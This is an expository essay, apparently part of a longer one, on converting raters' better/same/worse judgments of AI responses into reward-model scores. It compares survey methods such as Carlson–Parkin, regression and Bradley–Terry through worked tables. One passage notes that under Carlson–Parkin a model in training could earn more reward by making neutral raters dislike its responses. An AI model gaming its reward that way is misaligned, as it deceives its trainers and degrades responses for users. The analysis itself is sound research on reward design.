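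When questions had two possible answers, response times showed which group had the higher average in every comparison of attitudes to risk and of satisfaction with work and social life, but in only some comparisons of overall happiness. With three answers they never did, because a person in the middle category can be far from one threshold and close to the other. Liu and Netzer conclude that surveys that record response times may work better with only two answers.

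Comparisons of AI responses usually have two possible answers, so this method could suit them well. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift–diffusion model, in which a rater's leaning starts at zero and drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap, *d*, with random fluctuations along the way. The rater chooses the first response when the leaning reaches ½ and the second when it reaches −½. The probability of choosing the first is then L(*d*), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Since the average final position equals the drift multiplied by the average time,

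d = average final position / average time

The next table applies this to a pair of responses that are nearly equal and a pair that divides raters sharply.

| | Raters' reward gaps | Share preferring the first | Average time | Bradley–Terry gap | Gap from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | 0.39 for everyone | 60% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Contested pair | 4 for 60%, −4 for 40% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

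Raters decide twice as fast on the contested pair, and their times give the true average gap, 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. The simple formula is exact here because both camps take equally long. If their times differ, it gives slower raters too much weight. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) develops an estimator for the average preference of a mixed group of anonymous raters. It also estimates where the boundaries are instead of setting them at ½.

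The unit still comes from an assumption, since multiplying the drift, the fluctuations and the boundaries by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times. Measuring the times is also harder than in a one-line survey question, because a rater may take longer when a response is long or when the instructions require an explanation. Kaufmann and colleagues had difficulty using response times in the MultiPref data, probably because of its complex rating procedure, and got better results from agreement between raters. Standard preference datasets do not record times, although doing so would take little effort.

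### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need correct distances between rewards to find the best response. Any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough, because it ranks every pair of responses correctly. As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was the preferred one in its pair, and use the classifier's score as the reward. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and found the classifier effective.

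Large reward gaps are hard to estimate, which is one reason to rely only on the order of the rewards. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, a small error in a predicted preference probability *p* becomes an error in the reward gap roughly 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as large. An error of one percentage point changes the gap by 0.04 when raters are evenly split and by about 0.5 when 98% agree.

The argument holds for picking the best of several responses, but not for training with a penalty. In the next table, three responses start out equally likely, β is 1, and two sets of rewards rank them in the same order.

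| Method | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three draws, rewards 0, 1, 2 | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Best of three draws, rewards 0, 1, 4 | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Training with a penalty, rewards 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Training with a penalty, rewards 0, 1, 4 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

Picking the best of three responses gives the same result under both sets of rewards, but training with a penalty gives different results. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the best response gets nearly all the probability under either set, so the distances between rewards matter less for any single prompt. They still matter if improving the model on some prompts makes it worse on others, or if it has to either guess or say it doesn't know.

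The argument also assumes that there is one true order to preserve. For Responses C and D, the average of the raters' original values puts C first, and the average of their exponentials puts D first. A reward model that picks the best of several responses needs only an order, but it cannot follow both orders. Comparisons avoid this particular problem, because taking the exponential of a rater's values never changes which response that rater prefers. If raters' values for the two responses are independent, about 54% prefer C on either scale. A model trained on those comparisons would rank C first because most raters prefer it, even if the exponential scale were the right one and D had the higher average value.

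## What happens when the survey methods are applied to ratings of AI responses?

The survey methods convert the answers to one question into an average, using formulas that don't depend on the question's subject. Suppose raters report whether each AI response is better than, about the same as or worse than a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The shares of raters' answers in these three categories are U, S and D, as in a business survey. Most other parts of the survey problem also have a counterpart in AI ratings.

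| Business survey | Ratings of AI responses |
|---|---|
| Firms answering in one month | Raters judging one response |
| Expected growth, measured from no change | Quality, measured from the reference answer |
| "Up", "same", "down" | "Better", "about the same", "worse" |
| Hundreds or thousands of answers a month | Usually three to five ratings per response |
| Official growth figure, published later | Checkable outcome, such as tests passed, for some tasks |
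| Answers about past changes | Grades on tasks with a checkable outcome |
| Answers about expected changes | Grades on tasks without one |

No published work appears to have applied the balance, Carlson–Parkin or regression method to reward models, so the calculation below is new, and it uses made-up shares. The closest existing work is the ordered logit of Afsharrad and colleagues, which uses the same thresholds for every pair of responses, much as Carlson and Parkin used the same thresholds for every survey.

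### Six conversions of the same answers

Take two new responses to one prompt. For Response A, 40% of raters answer "better", 50% "about the same" and 10% "worse". For Response B, the shares are 55%, 15% and 30%.

| Method | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| Regression, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |
| Carlson–Parkin, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 1.63 | B |
| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 1.39 | 0.61 | A |
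| Bradley–Terry, ties as half a win | 0.62 | 0.51 | A |
| Ordered logit, thresholds at −1 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | B |

The units differ from row to row, so only the order within a row is meaningful. That order can change between rows because neither response does better at every level of the rating scale. More raters find A at least as good as the reference (90%, against 70% for B), but more find B better than the reference (55%, against 40% for A).

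The balance and the regression method differ only in how much weight they give a "better" (α) relative to a "worse" (β). The balance sets the two weights equal. B has 15 points more "better" ratings and 20 points more "worse" ratings, so it scores higher if α is more than 4/3 of β.

If ties count as half a win, Bradley–Terry has to agree with the balance, because the share of wins is then (1 + balance)/2. Dropping the ties increases A's lead, since only one in five of A's remaining votes is against it.

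The ordered logit and the Bradley–Terry model both assume logistic noise of a fixed size, but they rank the responses differently. The next table shows the assumptions separately. All three rows use a logistic curve, and the last row is the Carlson–Parkin method with that curve.

| Indifference band | Spread of raters' values | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each response | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.52 |
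| Shared | Fixed | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Shared | Different for each response | 0.69 | 1.62 |

Sharing the band reverses the order of A and B. If each response can have its own band, the model fits B's few "about the same" answers with a narrow band (λ = 0.32, compared with 1.30 for A). If the band is shared and the spread is fixed, the model can only fit those answers by moving B's score away from the band. The fit is still poor, because the model predicts 41% "about the same" answers for B and the actual share is 15%. The width of the shared band doesn't affect the order, because the best-fitting score always rises with (1 − D)/(1 − U), which is 1.50 for A and 1.56 for B.

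Letting the spread vary then raises B's lead from 0.06 to 0.93. As with the French inflation experts, the scarcity of neutral answers makes B's curve very wide, with a standard deviation of 5.02 compared with 1.30 for A. The choice of curve hardly matters here, since B's estimated average is 1.63 with a normal curve and 1.62 with a logistic one. But both curves have a single peak. If B split raters into two groups, one at 2 and one at −2, with the neutral raters at 0, its true average is only 0.5.

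### When more "worse" votes raise the score

The Carlson–Parkin method is also unsuitable as a reward because its average can rise when some raters lower their rating of a response. Suppose 5% of raters change their answer about B from "about the same" to "worse", so that the shares become 55%, 10% and 35%. The balance falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and the ordered logit score also falls, but the Carlson–Parkin average rises from 1.63 to 1.97.

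The reason is in the equation for the upper threshold, which rearranges to

μ = λ − z_U σ

The share answering "better" has not changed, so z_U stays at −0.13 and the average is 1 + 0.13σ. With fewer neutral answers, the estimated spread σ rises from 5.0 to 7.7, which raises the average. Whenever more than half of raters answer "better" and that share stays fixed, fewer neutral answers raise the estimated average.

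This would give an economist an odd estimate in an unusual month, but a language model in training could earn a higher reward by making previously neutral raters dislike its responses.

### Three raters are not a survey

With three raters and three possible answers, there are ten sets of counts. The Carlson–Parkin formula needs at least one rater in every category, so it works for only one of the ten, where each answer gets one vote and the average is zero. That set would occur 12% of the time for A and 15% of the time for B. In all other cases, the result would depend on the correction for empty categories.

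A developer can always calculate the balance, but with three raters per response the result depends mostly on chance. It would rank A first 42% of the time, B first 38% of the time, and tie them the rest of the time. For the true difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the developer would need about 1,900 raters for each response. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people completed 25.2 ratings an hour. At that rate, 1,900 ratings take about 75 hours.

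Even much smaller panels are expensive. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) describes a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images and videos. The dataset cost about $150,000, with at least three raters for each training item. The paper describes the 15 raters that the International Telecommunication Union suggests as impractical. Even with 15 raters, A would receive no "worse" ratings about one time in five.

Raters are often divided, as they were over B. In the data examined in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), four raters compared each pair of responses, and they disagreed over which was better in about 39% of pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

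*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends collecting more ratings per item when evaluating AI systems, as an efficient way to get statistically significant results. A developer training a reward model has a stronger reason to spread ratings over many items, because the model has to learn what makes a response good for many kinds of prompt.

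### A network never sees the shares

A survey analyst calculates U, S and D for a month and then converts them, while a reward model learns from individual ratings of many different responses. The first version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public chatbot rankings. One such ranking used more than 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually takes part in one.

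The network compensates for this by pooling similar responses, which distorts some conversions less than others. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish A from B and is trained on equal numbers of ratings of each. The pooled shares are then 47.5%, 32.5% and 20%.

| Method | Average of the separate results | Result from pooled shares |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Regression, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
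| Carlson–Parkin, λ = 1 | 1.15 | 0.86 |

The balance and the regression formula are weighted sums of the shares, so converting each rating to a number and then averaging gives the same result as converting the shares. If a developer codes each "better" as 2, each "about the same" as 0 and each "worse" as −1, and trains with squared error, the model learns the regression estimate, even from one rating per response. The Carlson–Parkin formula is not a weighted sum, so its result for a group depends on which responses the network groups together.

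The regression method therefore fits reward models best, but estimating α and β requires a measured figure, as does setting λ in the Carlson–Parkin method. If λ is the same for all responses, a wrong value changes only the unit of the scores. But if raters apply a wider band to poems than to code, the scores for the two are in different units, and no official statistic would reveal the difference.

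### Asking raters for their thresholds

Henzel and Wollmershäuser avoided the need for official figures by asking experts how far inflation would have to move before they changed their answer. Because these thresholds come from outside the series, past estimates don't have to be revised when new data arrive, as Henzel and Wollmershäuser point out. A reward model with thresholds fixed in the same way could keep the same unit from one training run to the next.

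Experts could answer in percentage points, but the quality of a response has no such unit. A question about code could use tests instead: "The reference passes six of ten tests. How many would another response have to pass before you marked it 'better'?" A rater who answers eight has a threshold of two tests. For an essay, the developer could ask about the number of factual errors, but style has no similar measure.

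The question adds little time compared with the rating itself. If it takes five minutes, 1,000 raters need about 83 hours in total. Collecting three ratings for each of the 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2's final dataset would take about 2,500 hours at the speed reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

The answers may be poor, however. Of the 437 experts who replied to Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 35 put both thresholds on the same side of the current inflation rate, even though the thresholds are supposed to form a band around it. Raters may also state a threshold as a number of tests only because the question asks for one, even though they judge code mainly by how easy it is to read. A developer can check for this by comparing the stated thresholds with the grades the same raters give to responses whose test results are known.

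### Collecting numbers from some of the raters

The most direct remedy is to ask raters for a number. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. They divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation and trained a language model so that the difference between its implied rewards for the two responses matched the scaled amount.

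One argument for numerical ratings rests on a theorem. Suppose each of two language models gives the better response to one of two prompts. Two developers can agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

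In the experiment closest to this theorem, the two models differed on three prompts, and people also reported which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. This suggests that the amounts contain information about trade-offs, but the same people supplied the amounts and the overall choice, and some may have tried to make the two agree.

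The gains in ordinary training were smaller. Models trained on amounts and models trained on comparisons favoured the better response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1% respectively. With pairs weighted by amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on comparisons did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The evidence is weak, because the model only assumes logistic noise among judgements of the same pair. The distribution of amounts across thousands of different pairs also depends on how much the responses in each pair differ, which the model does not predict.

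Raters reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. A developer who needs only α and β could collect amounts for a tenth of the comparisons, which would add about 1% or less to the total rating time. If "better" averaged 2 and "worse" averaged −1, the developer would have the values used for A and B above. AI judges could reduce the human work further. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to combine human ratings of a subsample with AI ratings of everything, and finds that even AI ratings that predict human ones only moderately well reduce the number of human reviews needed. The method assumes the human ratings are correct, so it cannot correct any bias in them.

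People may overstate the amounts because nobody actually paid. If they overstate all amounts by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the error, but they may overstate some kinds of improvement more than others. Raters may also favor length too much. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in a response's length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, nearly three times the figure for lists and headings, after accounting for the prompt and the model that wrote the response. Longer responses may be more useful, so this may not all be bias. But if a developer uses such numbers to set the unit, any excessive preference for length becomes part of the unit.

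### Keeping the neutral answer

Adding "about the same" to the form takes almost no effort, and the share of raters who choose it helps distinguish a mild preference from a divided one. Without that option, if the neutral raters chose at random, 65% of raters would pick A over the reference and 62.5% would pick B, so the two responses would look almost alike.

The likely bias is that some raters choose the neutral answer to save effort. Suppose a tenth of raters always do so.

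| Method | A, all careful | A, a tenth neutral by habit | B, all careful | B, a tenth neutral by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Carlson–Parkin, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 0.96 |

The balance shrinks by 10% for both responses, so their order stays the same. The Carlson–Parkin average falls by 14% for A and 41% for B, so the method that relies most on the neutral share is also distorted most when raters misuse the neutral option.

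A developer can make the neutral answer less tempting by requiring the same amount of work for every answer. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Under that rule, answering "about the same" would save little time, although raters might find that answer easier to defend.

### Calibrating grades on outcomes

For reward models, the closest equivalent to official figures is checkable outcomes. Suppose raters grade coding responses against a reference that passes 60% of a set of tests. If the responses graded "better" pass 80% on average, those graded "about the same" pass 60% and those graded "worse" pass 50%, then α is 20 percentage points and β is 10. Shares like A's would mean an expected gain of 7 points over the reference, and shares like B's a gain of 8. The score then has a checkable zero, the reference's pass rate, and a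 checkable unit, percentage points of tests passed.

*SCRIBE* (2026) describes a similar method for AI systems that use software tools. An AI judge scores each step of a task from 0 to 3, and the developers calculate how often the whole task succeeds after each score. If tasks succeed about as often after a 2 as after a 3, they raise the reward for a 2. They do this separately for each type of step, so a 2 can be worth more for one type than for another. The success of the whole task is an imperfect measure of a single step, because a task can fail after a good step if a later step is bad.

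*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. Rewards would then be comparable across prompts. This should remain true as the language model changes during training. Fixed values of α and β might not meet that standard, since α and β also drift in business surveys.

Tests are easy to run where they exist, but a developer who has them needs raters less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and isn't affected by flattery. Calibration is more useful for what developers may learn from it about grades on tasks without a test.

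Outcomes such as passed tests can also be the wrong target. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) finds that AI judges of code completions give more weight than human users do to whether the code works. It also finds that people who ask for edits to existing code care more about clarity than the judges do. Calibrating grades on passed tests would push a reward model in the same direction as these judges, because a response that is easier to read but passes no additional tests would get no extra reward.

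Applying the α and β estimated on code to stories requires the same kind of assumption as the second step of Pesaran's method, which gives an expected rise the same value as a reported one. The developer has to assume that "better" stands for an equally large improvement in code and in stories. The developer can test part of this assumption by estimating the values on mathematics problems and using them to predict test results for code. If those predictions are poor, the values are unlikely to work for stories.
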